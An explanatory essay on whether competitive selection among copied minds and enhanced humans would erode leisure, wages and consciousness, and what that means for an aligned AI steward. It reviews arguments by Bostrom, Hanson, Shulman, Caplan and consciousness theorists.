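# Competitive selection among uploaded and enhanced humans, and whether an AI steward should resist it

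## What is the worry, and what would make minds subject to selection?

Some philosophers and economists think that human nature could change a great deal in the future without anyone deciding to change it. Technology may one day let people copy their minds as software, or redesign their own brains and their children's genes, and some people would use these powers much more than others. Those who worked hardest and spent everything they earned on making more of themselves would leave the most successors, who would take after them. Over many generations, such people could become most of the population, while leisure, play and perhaps even conscious experience dwindled. This process is called selection, and it happens when inherited traits affect how many copies or offspring their bearers leave. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result an "evolutionary future", one in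 which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi leaves open whether such a future would be bad.

Selection could change what people want even under the care of a powerful AI that is instructed to serve the wishes of humanity's descendants and does so well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 people in every thousand want some leisure and one wants only to work and make more copies. In each round, the 999 replace themselves one for one, and the worker's lineage doubles. After ten rounds there are 1,024 workers and still 999 people who want leisure, and after twenty there are more than a million workers. Nearly the whole population now has no use for leisure, although nobody was talked out of wanting it, lost property or faced a threat, and the AI never acted against anybody's wishes. It is hard to say whether the AI has succeeded or failed.

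An upload (also called an "emulation" or "em") is a human mind that runs as software built from a detailed brain scan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, outlines the procedure: freeze the brain, slice it, scan the slices, use software to reconstruct the neurons and the strength of their connections, and run the reconstruction using models of how those parts behave. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which an engineer can do without understanding the program.

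*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that reproduces the causes at work inside a brain as well as the resulting behaviour. A language model trained on a person's diary, the report's example, would not count. Asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

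Work on real brains has reached insects. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains, but as of late 2025 no method could record every spike from every neuron in any animal's brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly walking and grooming using a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the model cannot form memories.

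An enhanced human is a biological person with abilities or motives altered by genetic selection, gene editing, drugs or implants. A steward, like the AI in the example above, is a very powerful system that looks after civilization for humans and their descendants. It is "aligned", meaning that it reliably tries to do what they would want. A singleton is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single highest decision-making power. That power could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that people everywhere share and enforce. A steward might be a singleton, or it might look after one country among many. This matters because Bostrom argues that a power that restrains selection at home loses ground to rivals that do not.

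### The three conditions

Selection requires a population whose members differ, a way for those differences to pass at least partly from parent to offspring, and differences that affect how many offspring each parent leaves. Genes are only one way to meet these conditions. When all three hold, the population shifts towards the types with the highest fitness, which means only the expected number of copies or offspring a type leaves in a given environment. The environment includes laws, taxes and other people's attitudes, so the same type can have high fitness in one society and low fitness in another.

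Uploads would easily meet the conditions for selection. People differ in ambition, in how they feel about death, and in how much they would enjoy the company of their own copies. A copy would inherit the original's entire mind, including everything it had learned, whereas a child inherits only half of each parent's genes. Hanson thinks this fidelity would make a lineage's values less likely to change through ideas picked up from outsiders. Uploads would also reproduce at different rates. Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and agrees to be copied if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. Uploads who require less for a life worth living would make more copies than those who require more, and many would refuse to be copied at all.

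Hanson's lawyer lives in a world without human-level AI, where clients still need human minds. Hanson expected the upload era to end once such AI became cheap enough, and a world with a steward is presumably past that point. Uploads there might have little labour to sell, and would have to pay for copies out of investments or public support. That changes which traits are fit, but uploads would still reproduce at different rates. If a government guaranteed every upload an income and put no limit on copying, those who most wanted copies would end up with the most. Bostrom expects such a programme to go bankrupt very quickly.

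Enhanced humans meet the conditions for selection less fully. A change to an egg, sperm cell or embryo can be inherited biologically. The effects of a drug or implant cannot, but parents who did well with one may well buy it for their children, so its use can pass down much as a religion does. Reproduction is also slow, since a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes about 15 years to mature. Even so, family size already varies with traits that run in families. Bostrom cites research in which Catholic women had about 20 percent higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and university-educated women had 35 percent lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. These differences need not be genetic. Selection can also act on traits passed on through upbringing, provided that children mostly keep them, though often they do not.

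### Why exact copying would not stop it

Uploads could evolve even if they were copied almost perfectly, because copying errors are only one source of variety among them, and probably the least important. Bostrom accepts that digital copying can be close to perfect. Error-correcting codes would make accidental changes negligible, and an upload could check a copy against the original before switching it on.

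The first people to upload would already differ from one another, so selection among them would require no mutation. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today would upload if they could, copy themselves many times and give up leisure if that raised their fitness. Hanson expected the values of the few most extreme founders to become dominant soon after copying began. This kind of selection stops once a single lineage has taken over, and can resume only when new differences appear.

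Copies of an upload would come to differ because minds learn. Two copies are identical only at the moment of copying, and their different experiences then make them diverge. Hanson suspects that someone with a million copies would try even harder to be different from them. He points to identical twins, who by his account differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart. Most of what an animal learns dies with it or has to be learned again by its young, whereas an upload who had come to dislike holidays would pass that dislike on in full to its copies.

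People would also change themselves on purpose. Bostrom describes uploads who stop doing their own arithmetic, then phrasing, then planning, and buy specialist mental modules for each job instead. Modules from different minds could combine in unpredicted ways. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) goes further and describes something close to a breeding programme. An experimenter puts thousands or millions of copies of one upload through different kinds of teaching, or through software versions of drugs and brain surgery. The experimenter then tests them all, uses the best performers as the template for the next generation and deletes the rest. Shulman expects most of the alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive, which would be enough for the selection to work.

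The same paper gives the best reason to think that variety could be kept down. A group of copies could agree that each member will run only briefly before a fresh copy from the same saved state replaces it, so that no member lives long enough for its values to drift. This might well work within the group, but it does nothing about the differences between that group and others. It also makes the group reproduce its own type more faithfully, which strengthens the second condition while weakening the first. Bostrom thinks that a society might have to ban experiment, enhancement and any reorganization of itself to rule out new variants altogether, and that few people would want to live in it.

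### Why people today do not already live this way

Few people want as many descendants as possible, even though such a drive would seem to be an evolutionary advantage. A man who had it would donate to every sperm bank that would take him, and a woman would become an egg donor. Yet couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. People inherited a liking for sex and for bringing up children, not a desire for descendants in the abstract, and contraception lets them satisfy that liking without having many children. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human dispositions suit an older environment and have not caught up with the present one.

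He expects that they would catch up if technology and society stayed as they are. People might evolve a direct wish for offspring or a strong aversion to birth control, or a culture that prized large families might spread faster than any gene. Both he and Hanson use the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, whose families averaged nine children.

The second half of Bostrom's argument concerns income. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that this could not last, because better-paid workers would raise more surviving children until wages fell back. Living standards have nonetheless risen for two centuries, which Bostrom attributes to two constraints on population growth, people's limited interest in having children and the slowness of human reproduction. Uploading would remove the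 second constraint at once, and selection would then erode the first. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, estimate that fast, exact copying could produce, in a fraction of one lifetime, population changes that would take humans centuries. Income might then fall towards the Malthusian limit, where it only just covers the cost of staying alive or running.

People clearly do not maximise their number of offspring, but it is less certain whether selection will eventually change this. Hanson called present low fertility a "temporary aberration", but he also thought the world was changing too fast for ordinary human evolution to keep up. Assadi argues similarly that when technology changes quickly, the conditions that suit an institutional practice disappear before it can spread everywhere. Meanwhile, many practices that look like competitive handicaps survive.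 For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. For selection to have a strong effect again, either technological change must slow down or generations must become much shorter, as they would with uploading.

### Whether the past is a reason for trust

Evolution began with unconscious single cells and led to people, who then produced science, wealth and longer lives. That record is a natural reason to expect evolution to keep turning out well. Bostrom calls this expectation the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, and has two objections to it.

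One problem is that the record of success may reflect luck. If life died out before thinking beings evolved on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, the thinkers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken history of success. Human beings would see the same past whether the odds had been good or terrible, so our existence is little evidence of what the odds were. This seems right about the evolution of intelligence. It has less force against the last ten thousand years, since observers could have existed even if their lives had grown steadily worse over that time.

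Bostrom puts more weight on his other objection, that a trend can be real, even inevitable, and still stop. The disequilibrium matters here because it suggests that recent prosperity depends partly on a delay in human adaptation. Earlier history is mixed too. Assadi's main example is the spread of farming. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farmers outnumbered foragers and tended to win fights over territory. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than the people they displaced, and most people would probably have refused the exchange if given a choice. The example also gives the optimist some support, because farming led, thousands of years later, to most of what the optimist admires.

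None of this makes a bad outcome likely, and Bostrom does not say it is. He finds no strong reason to think either that the default course of evolution leads somewhere dreadful or that it doesn't, so he rejects confidence in either view.

The argument is more than thirty years old. Hanson published a fairly cheerful version in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994. He expected total wealth to grow, thought almost everyone could come out ahead, and argued that governments would do better to tax copying than to forbid it. Bostrom, whose paper was circulating in draft by May 2001, thought much the same mechanism could lead to a slow catastrophe in which complexity keeps increasing while everything people care about disappears. In 2010 Shulman turned from single copies to superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. He expected such groups to dominate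 an unregulated market, and also thought their unusual loyalty might make a singleton easier to build. Joe Carlsmith and Beren Millidge reopened the discussion in 2025 and 2026. Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete with agents he calls "locusts", which use all their resources to expand. Millidge suggested that competition may be the source of values like ours.

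## What would competition among copied uploads favour, and how fast?

People who like some leisure would also copy themselves, only more slowly, and selection needs no more than that difference in speed. Suppose that uploads come in two types. Growth-maximisers spend everything they have on multiplying, and double in number every month. Leisure-takers spend a fifth of their spare income on leisure and the rest on copies, so they grow at 0.8 of that rate and double about every 38 days. If R is the number of growth-maximisers for each leisure-taker, then after t months

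R(t) = R(0) × 2^((1 − 0.8) × t)

The 1 and the 0.8 are the two growth rates, in doublings per month. Only the gap between them matters, and a gap of 0.2 means that R doubles every five months. If one upload in a thousand starts as a growth-maximiser, the population changes like this:

| Months | Growth-maximisers per leisure-taker | Growth-maximisers' share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.03 | 3% |
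| 50 | 1.03 | 51% |
| 75 | 33 | 97% |
| 100 | 1,050 | 99.9% |

Hardly anyone would notice for the first two years, and most of the change would come in the four years after that. Starting with fewer growth-maximisers would protect the leisure-takers only a little, because each halving of the growth-maximisers' initial share adds just five months. If they began as one in a million, they would reach half the population after about 100 months. A single one among eight billion people would get there in under 14 years. The cost of leisure matters more. If the leisure-takers gave up only a fiftieth of their income instead of a fifth, the original estimate of 50 months would rise to 500.

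The leisure-takers' absolute numbers still grow enormously here. Bostrom distinguishes two ways one type can outcompete another. It can take the other's resources until the other dies out, or it can grow faster, so that the other's share of population and wealth shrinks even if its numbers hold steady or rise. He thinks the second would still be a disaster, because the faster-growing type would use up space, sunlight and matter that others could have put to better use.

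Above all, the example assumes that every copy of a growth-maximiser remains one for good. If one in a hundred lost interest in growth each month and started taking leisure, growth-maximisers would level off at a little over 90 percent of the population. If fifteen in a hundred did so, they would never become established. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how well a lineage can keep its members' values from drifting.

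The example also assumes that leisure adds nothing to a person's output, that nobody taxes or limits copying, and that there is always room for more copies. The assumption of unlimited room fails first. After a hundred monthly doublings, one founder would have about 10^30 copies, which would weigh two-thirds as much as Jupiter if each needed a gram of hardware. Well before then, uploads would be competing for limited hardware, and a type that spends a fifth of its income on leisure might be unable to pay its rent. The leisure-takers would then start to lose in Bostrom's first sense as well.

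### Why wages would fall

Settling other planets would not prevent the shortage. Bostrom points out that even a civilization expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially. The volume it fills would increase eightfold each time its age doubled, which takes a thousand years for a civilization that is a thousand years old. A population that doubles monthly increases eightfold every three months. Unless something else limits copying, income per head has to fall until people can no longer afford to copy themselves often.

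The fall would come through the labour market. As long as an upload can earn more than the rent on the computer that runs it, somebody gains by making another copy. In Shulman's account, the extra copies push wages down and the price of computing up until the two are equal. Few people need to take part. Hanson noted in 1994 that his contract lawyer could borrow the price of a new computer and leave the copy to work off the debt. If she accepted those terms, she could keep copying herself until lawyers' wages fell to the lowest level she would tolerate. There would then be more lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of her, and many of the others would be out of work.

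In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an upload economy, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once employers can choose among uploads of 1,000 different people and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. The forecast assumes that enough uploads are willing to copy themselves into new jobs and that uploads do not organise to avoid competing with one another. The extra pay that talent earns today would mostly vanish, because a brilliant lawyer would be as easy to copy as anyone else. Employers would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

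Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, rejects much of the book but accepts this part. Writing for Econlib (2016), he called the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but agreed that it would fit minds that people could copy like software. Hanson told Gizmodo that minimum wage laws could raise pay, but that a jurisdiction with a high minimum would lose ground to its competitors, and that businesspeople would evade the law by running hidden copies of themselves.

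The wage argument depends on human minds still having work to sell. Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived, which looks much less likely now than it did in 2016. If AI does most of the work, dividends or welfare payments, rather than wages, will limit copying.

Caplan and Hanson disagree most sharply about speed. Bostrom thought an upload population might double in days or less, while Hanson settled on a month as the doubling time for the whole economy. Hanson noted that 3D printers had made about half of their own parts in roughly three days, so even if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He also reasoned from history that if the next era outpaces industry by about as much as industry outpaced farming, the economy will double every one to four weeks.

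In a longer review for Econlib, Caplan called this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources, and said he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the current growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. He agreed that regulation would delay the start of the upload economy, but thought a city or nation that overcame the obstacles might quickly come to dominate the world, which is a strong reason to overcome them.

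Hanson's evidence is thin, because a printer that makes half its parts is far from a factory that makes everything, and two past jumps are weak evidence of a pattern. But even if Caplan's ceiling holds, it would only slow selection. In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) put the world economy's current doubling time at about 15 years. If uploads halved that time and could multiply no faster than the economy, the growth-maximisers in the example would take about 375 years to reach half the population, instead of four years.

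### Hanson's picture of an upload economy

*The Age of Em* describes a world with a vast number of uploads and very few originals. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Their members would be about as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state are today. Employers would have little reason to use anyone outside these clans, since they could train one good worker and then copy that worker as often as they liked. Everyone would know the big clans by a single name, such as "John", and would know roughly what to expect of any John they met. The big clans would discriminate against rarer types.

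Hanson expects this era to last only a year or two in calendar time, but it would feel like a thousand years or more to the typical upload, who would run about a thousand times faster than a human. At one doubling a month, two years would be too short for the growth-maximisers in the two-type example to get past 3 percent. The clans would win much sooner, because most of the selection would happen before the copying began, when firms chose a few hundred or a few thousand people out of billions to scan. Being good at a job and willing to have copies do it would improve a person's chances of being chosen more than a desire to have copies would.

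Those copies would work long hours, perhaps 12 in each day as they experienced it, and many would not exist for long. Hanson calls these short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work. An upload makes a spur at the start of the workday, and the spur stops running or retires by the end of the day. Many would last about an hour. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut the cost of a task by a factor of two or three, presumably because nobody has to pay for their evenings and nights. However, whatever a spur learns on the job is lost.

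In the 2012 talk, Hanson gave the example of a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day. Each morning a thousand copies of the plumber start running, and each does a two-hour job. Then all but one of them end, and the remaining copy has the rest of the day off before becoming the source of the next morning's thousand. But if the plumber is awake for 16 hours a day, the copies together spend 2,000 hours a day on plumbing and 14 on anything else, so work takes up more than 99 percent of their combined waking time.

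Hanson's uploads would spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings, without hunger, illness or dirt. After a few centuries of experience, their minds would become too inflexible to compete, but they could then retire and run very slowly at very little cost. They would still fall in love and form couples. Hanson thinks they would keep many human traits because nobody would yet understand brains well enough to rebuild them, so employers would have to use human minds largely unchanged.

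The blogger Scott Alexander thought that employers would soon find ways round this. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Alexander expects somebody to suppress uploads' sexual desire almost at once, then add stimulants, until the workers never want to think about anything except the task in front of them. Hanson answered that people often underrate how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this does not seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate tasks tend to lose out to colleagues who build relationships and play office politics, and love and sex help hold relationships together. He added that an upload economy would want to copy people like Alexander, who combined a demanding job as a psychiatrist with a great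 deal of writing, and that it would probably do so without drugging them.

This is a good argument for some leisure, but it makes the amount depend entirely on output. In the two-type example, selection would not remove a break that raises output enough to make up for the lost time, but a break ten minutes longer than necessary would slow growth. If a drug or a small software change gave the same refreshment in less time, it would replace the break. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that a firm would need to improve only a single upload, and only slightly, for its copies to take over an industry, so searching for such changes would be very profitable. Hanson limited his claim to the early part of the era and offered no long-term assurances.

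### Would employers choose docile people?

If firms can pick a thousand people out of billions, they need not pick anyone like the average worker. Caplan asked in Econlib why they would not pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. He thought this undermined most of *The Age of Em*, because Hanson keeps inferring what uploads would do from what people typically do. In a shorter Econlib assessment, Caplan dismissed talk of uploads' love lives and religion as silly.

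Caplan also expected the uploads to be slaves. He argued that neither most humans nor the law would regard them as people, and that their creators would decide whom to copy and what situation the copies woke up in. He saw no reason why employers would not use pain and the threat of death. Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if the bomb was late, and Caplan thought this fear motivated them powerfully. Slaveholders used to pay "breakers" to make rebellious slaves obedient, since docile slaves were cheaper to manage. Caplan suggested on Econlib that brain emulation would achieve the same result faster.

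Hanson agreed that uploads might be somewhat more submissive than people today and would work harder, but he pointed out in his reply on Overcoming Bias that human behaviour already varies widely in both. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians still understand them by analogy with people now. He did not rule out slavery, but noted that most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was fierce. Research on motivation suggests that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical labour and do little for work that requires careful thought or initiative. Slavery would also bring owners little profit when free workers cost hardly more than their hardware. On the law, Hanson observed in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless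 the first people to upload expected decent treatment, somebody would have to kill them against their will.

To measure their disagreement, Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged 80 percent of their content wrong. Going by Caplan's own details, Hanson counted 63 percent, and attributed half of that to Caplan's assumption that uploads would literally resemble robots, with no personalities or disagreements.

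Hanson's argument about pain and slavery is stronger than Caplan's, because he can cite evidence about how people work and Caplan mostly cannot. Caplan's point about selection is harder to answer. Evidence about typical workers, or even typical slaves, is a poor guide to the thousand most profitable people on Earth under conditions no employer has ever faced. Hanson's best analogy is to the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are rarely docile. But those people mostly run companies and countries or do highly original work, and an economy of trillions of uploads would also need many workers in ordinary jobs such as plumbing. It might well select for drive and originality in some jobs and for obedience in others.

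### Superorganisms

Shulman thinks competition would favour a different trait, the willingness to die for one's own copies. People do their best work for only part of the day, when they are rested and not yet bored. An employer could save an upload's state at such a moment, start a fresh copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Larger gains would come from breeding better workers through mass experiments. Both methods need huge numbers of copies to accept deletion. An upload who cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, whereas members of a superorganism would accept being deleted.

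Shulman thinks that some such people already exist. Derek Parfit, a philosopher, argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not being strictly the same individual, and on that view deletion in favour of a copy made last night need be no worse than forgetting an evening. When researchers asked philosophers whether a person survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds a perfect copy elsewhere, more than a third inclined towards yes, and slightly fewer towards no. Shulman admits that the survey question concerns a person's successor, not a sibling copy that was running at the same time. Other people might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Even an upload that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to make them care about one another if it was about to become two people and valued both equally.

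Competition would then spread the trait. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a lineage with a modest advantage in output can outbid the others for computers, and uploads who depend on wages can no longer afford to run. A superorganism would also profit more easily from its own improvements. Anyone who breeds a better worker has to stop it from copying itself so freely that wages collapse. An ordinary firm would have to rely on patents and the courts, but members of a superorganism could limit their own copying because they all want the group to prosper.

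The last step in Shulman's argument is rivalry between states. A country that banned all this would grow more slowly than one that allowed it, and with doubling times of weeks it might soon face a much stronger neighbour. War would add to the permissive country's advantage. Suppose a country could destroy its rival with a surprise attack but would lose 90 percent of its own people in the retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for a nation of individuals, but a nation of superorganisms could replace its dead as soon as it had built new hardware, and might regard the loss as ordinary turnover. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would come to predominate unless some form of global governance could control the competition.

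In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected to nearly every step of Shulman's argument. He wrote that successful species and organisations build strong loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. Members of a firm, for example, share values more closely than members of a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of continuing work. Constantly restarting everyone from one saved state would prevent the drift, but it would also discard what each copy had learned, and it may be impossible to merge what a thousand specialists know into one mind. The copy that is best on average could be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Hanson also doubted that loyalty could be increased without a loss elsewhere. Human minds have evolved over a long time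 to work in close teams, so pushing them further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

Hanson also objected that property, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains Shulman wants. An upload could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making it, including when that life would end if the copy ran out of money. Everyone would need property rights anyway, if only to guard against theft and enslavement by other people's copies, and applying the same rules within a clan would take little extra effort. Hanson saw "no coordinate-by-values free lunch", though he expected upload organisations to be somewhat larger than today's.

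Hanson's reply is strong against superorganisms the size of a civilization, but much weaker against the claim about which individuals would do well. His own spurs and plumbers routinely accept an early end, out of loyalty or because they signed a contract, and somebody who could not face it would be a poor candidate for copying. So both men expect selection to favour people who do not much mind when a particular copy stops.

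### Would play survive as a way of showing off?

Bostrom calls one possible outcome of this competition "All-Work-And-No-Fun". Much of what gives life meaning comes from things people do for their own sake, such as joking, dancing, sport, friendship, art and bringing up children. Enjoying these things helped our ancestors reproduce, but it may not help anyone in future. The fittest way to live might be constant, intense, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of economic output. The workers in this scenario are conscious (Bostrom treats the loss of consciousness as a separate danger), but he thinks their world would have lost most of what makes life valuable.

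One fairly hopeful reply is that play might survive as a signal even if it made nobody more productive. Evolutionary theorists explain much apparently useless behaviour as costly signalling. Only a healthy peacock can carry the burden of a large tail, so peahens who prefer large tails get healthy mates. Humour, dancing and poetry may likewise have spread because they are hard to fake and reveal a quick mind or a fit body. If uploads also had qualities that others could not easily see, they might need to keep making jokes and writing poems to advertise them.

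Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this. First, many of the extravagant displays in nature exist to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, there may be less wasteful ways to prove one's quality. Lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches, and in future an auditor might be able to inspect a mind directly and certify what it found. Third, a costly signal need not be worth anything in itself, so a society could keep signalling even if it lost its songs. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs destroyed great quantities of their own wealth in public.

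The point about auditing seems the most damaging for uploads. Shulman expects their makers to test copies exhaustively, put them through staged situations and observe their software directly, which would reveal far more than a poem could. A clan with millions of members would also have a long public record. Hanson expects uploads to show off less than people do now, partly because they would be poorer and others would already know them so well. He thinks they would still show off, especially their abilities and their loyalty to their teams. That leaves some room for play, though perhaps not much that a stranger would enjoy.

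### Are such lives worth creating?

Hanson does not regard his forecast as a tragedy. He argued the point online with Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI. Armstrong wanted to avoid a Malthusian future of hard work, little choice and constant death. Hanson replied that most animals and most humans in history had lived near subsistence, so Armstrong seemed committed to thinking it would have been better if they had never existed. He suspected that Armstrong really wanted people like himself to go on dominating the world. Armstrong said that he would have preferred those past lives to be better, not more numerous. He would gladly accept a future with no mathematicians, no men and no copies of himself if that would avoid Hanson's. He wanted plenty of change, but towards more freedom, excitement and fun.

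When another participant pressed Hanson to compare his forecast with life now, he said it would add trillions of uploads with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him. He has argued elsewhere that keeping everyone rich would require strict limits on population. In a discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (*Superintelligence 18*), he described such a policy as abundance for people who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who do not exist yet. This comparison assumes that somebody who is never created can be poor. Many philosophers would say that nobody exists to suffer the loss, in which case Armstrong's policy harms no one.

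They also disagreed about deletion. Armstrong saw a world full of death. Hanson thought almost any competitive future would contain a great deal of death if death is defined broadly enough, but that people's terror of dying depends on how they think of it. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes Hanson's comparison with software, in which erasing the last copy is a serious loss but erasing one made a few hours ago usually isn't. On his account, an upload who lets a spur end is choosing not to remember an afternoon. This is plausible for a spur that lasts an hour and has a near-identical twin still running. It is less plausible the longer the copy lives and the more it acquires friends or plans of its own. Hanson tries to limit this problem by having teams start, finish and retire together.

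Everything then depends on whether the lives would be worth living. Caplan thought that if uploads were conscious their lives would be hard, "if not hellish", and he was little reassured that nearly every animal has lived at subsistence too. Hanson answers that poverty would not mean misery, because an upload with a tiny income could still live among beautiful things and never be ill. Another participant in the *Superintelligence* discussion replied that uploads who cared about such comforts would lose out to those who cared only about the job, at least where comfort distracted them from it. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not be too distracting, but thought they could still be luxurious.

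Hanson's own economics gives a further reason for caution. If the lawyer whose copies take over the trade is the one who asks for least, competition will tend to push new lives down towards being barely worth living for those who live them. Hanson does say that most uploads would think it good to be an upload, and he may be right. But the thousand plumbers at work during the two-hour shift all remember a life of mostly leisure, so their opinion of their lives may not reflect how much of the plumbers' total experience is work.

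## Could competition remove conscious experience?

In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, competition ends with nobody experiencing anything. Engineers learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that do particular jobs, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect these modules to parts of other minds. Modules from different people might need training before they could exchange signals. Modules that followed a common standard would work with more of the others and earn more, which would give their makers a reason to standardise. If several standards survived, some modules could specialise in translating between them.

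Hiring a mental function then becomes cheaper than keeping one, so Bostrom's uploads give up their own arithmetic, phrasing and planning, leaving the planning to an executive module that scans an upload's goals and manages its money accordingly. Some uploads would rather go on thinking for themselves. Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans, and expects more efficient uploads to outcompete them. He does not spell out the last step. An upload that has hired out its calculation, speech and decisions has little left to do except pay for them, and a rival could save money by dropping what remains. The economy would then consist of modules trading with each other, with no whole mind among them.

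Bostrom describes a society with no conscious beings as, in a sense, an "uninhabited society". It might contain single modules, vast colonies of them, or systems as complex as a human mind but designed very differently. Some might be far more intelligent than anything alive today. He compares these systems to companies and states, which most people value only for what they do for human beings. Most people would close a company that did nobody any good without thinking they had wronged it. Similarly, a surgeon who removes the source of a patient's epilepsy does not harm the piece of brain. Without conscious beings, all the society's wealth would benefit nobody.

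Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so he does not object to replacing biology as such and would count a world of conscious machines as inhabited. His scenario, in which competition removes conscious experience, requires that some efficient systems can do the work of conscious minds without being conscious, and that competition would select for them. He defends neither premise at length, and claims only that we have no good reason to be confident they are false.

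### Does experience come with the work?

According to computational functionalism, a system is conscious if and only if it performs the right kind of computation. In one account of that computation, global workspace theory, a brain runs many specialised processes side by side, and a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. Broadcasting lets people apply everything they know to a new problem, so competition would tend to preserve it wherever work needs this flexibility. Some AI systems already contain structures similar to a workspace, according to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026).

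The theory is less reassuring about modules. A module that receives an arithmetic problem and returns an answer doesn't need to broadcast anything, so a market in such modules could leave less and less of the world's thinking in anyone's workspace. On the other hand, the modules might form a workspace together. The philosopher Ned Block imagined organising the population of China to work like a brain, and thought it bizarre that this could produce a group mind. David Chalmers replied in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that it seems just as strange for a mass of neurons to produce a mind, and yet it does. If he is right, a group of modules could form a single mind, although trade between them wouldn't guarantee the right connections.

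Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical structure rather than its function. Its measure, Φ (phi), is how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Φ is zero in a feed-forward system, where signals never loop back, so the theory counts such a system as unconscious. Yet a feed-forward system can compute any function from inputs to outputs. On this theory, an unconscious system could therefore produce any behaviour that a system with loops can, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out. This supports part of Bostrom's first premise, but not the part about efficiency. The feed-forward version needs more parts, according to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), so it might use too many resources to compete.

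Ordinary computers are more plausible winners. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall, Tononi and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic computer that exactly simulates a small system of on-off units. The two do the same things, but integrated information theory implies that they do not have the same experience. The paper concludes that a computer could match human behaviour, possibly even by simulating every neuron, without having human experience.

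On that view, most uploads would lack human experience from the start, so outsourcing could remove little of it. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows an exception for a silicon brain whose physical causes and effects closely resemble those of a natural one. But the owner of such a machine would have to compete with people who ran the same mind on ordinary chips. Customers could not tell the two apart by their work, so the cheaper hardware would presumably win.

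A third group of theorists ties consciousness to life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of living things than of computation. *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, October 2026) concludes that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes.

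In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), Steve Fleming objects to an argument that defines intelligence as performing functions of any kind, because under that definition nothing an AI did could count as evidence of consciousness. He relies on research in humans that has linked consciousness to particular functions, such as making information widely available and monitoring one's own thinking. He thinks that experiments could show whether those functions need biology, and that engineers might one day reproduce any biological detail that turned out to matter. Fleming is right that a definition should not settle whether an AI is conscious. But a function that accompanies consciousness in a human brain might occur without it in a system of a different design.

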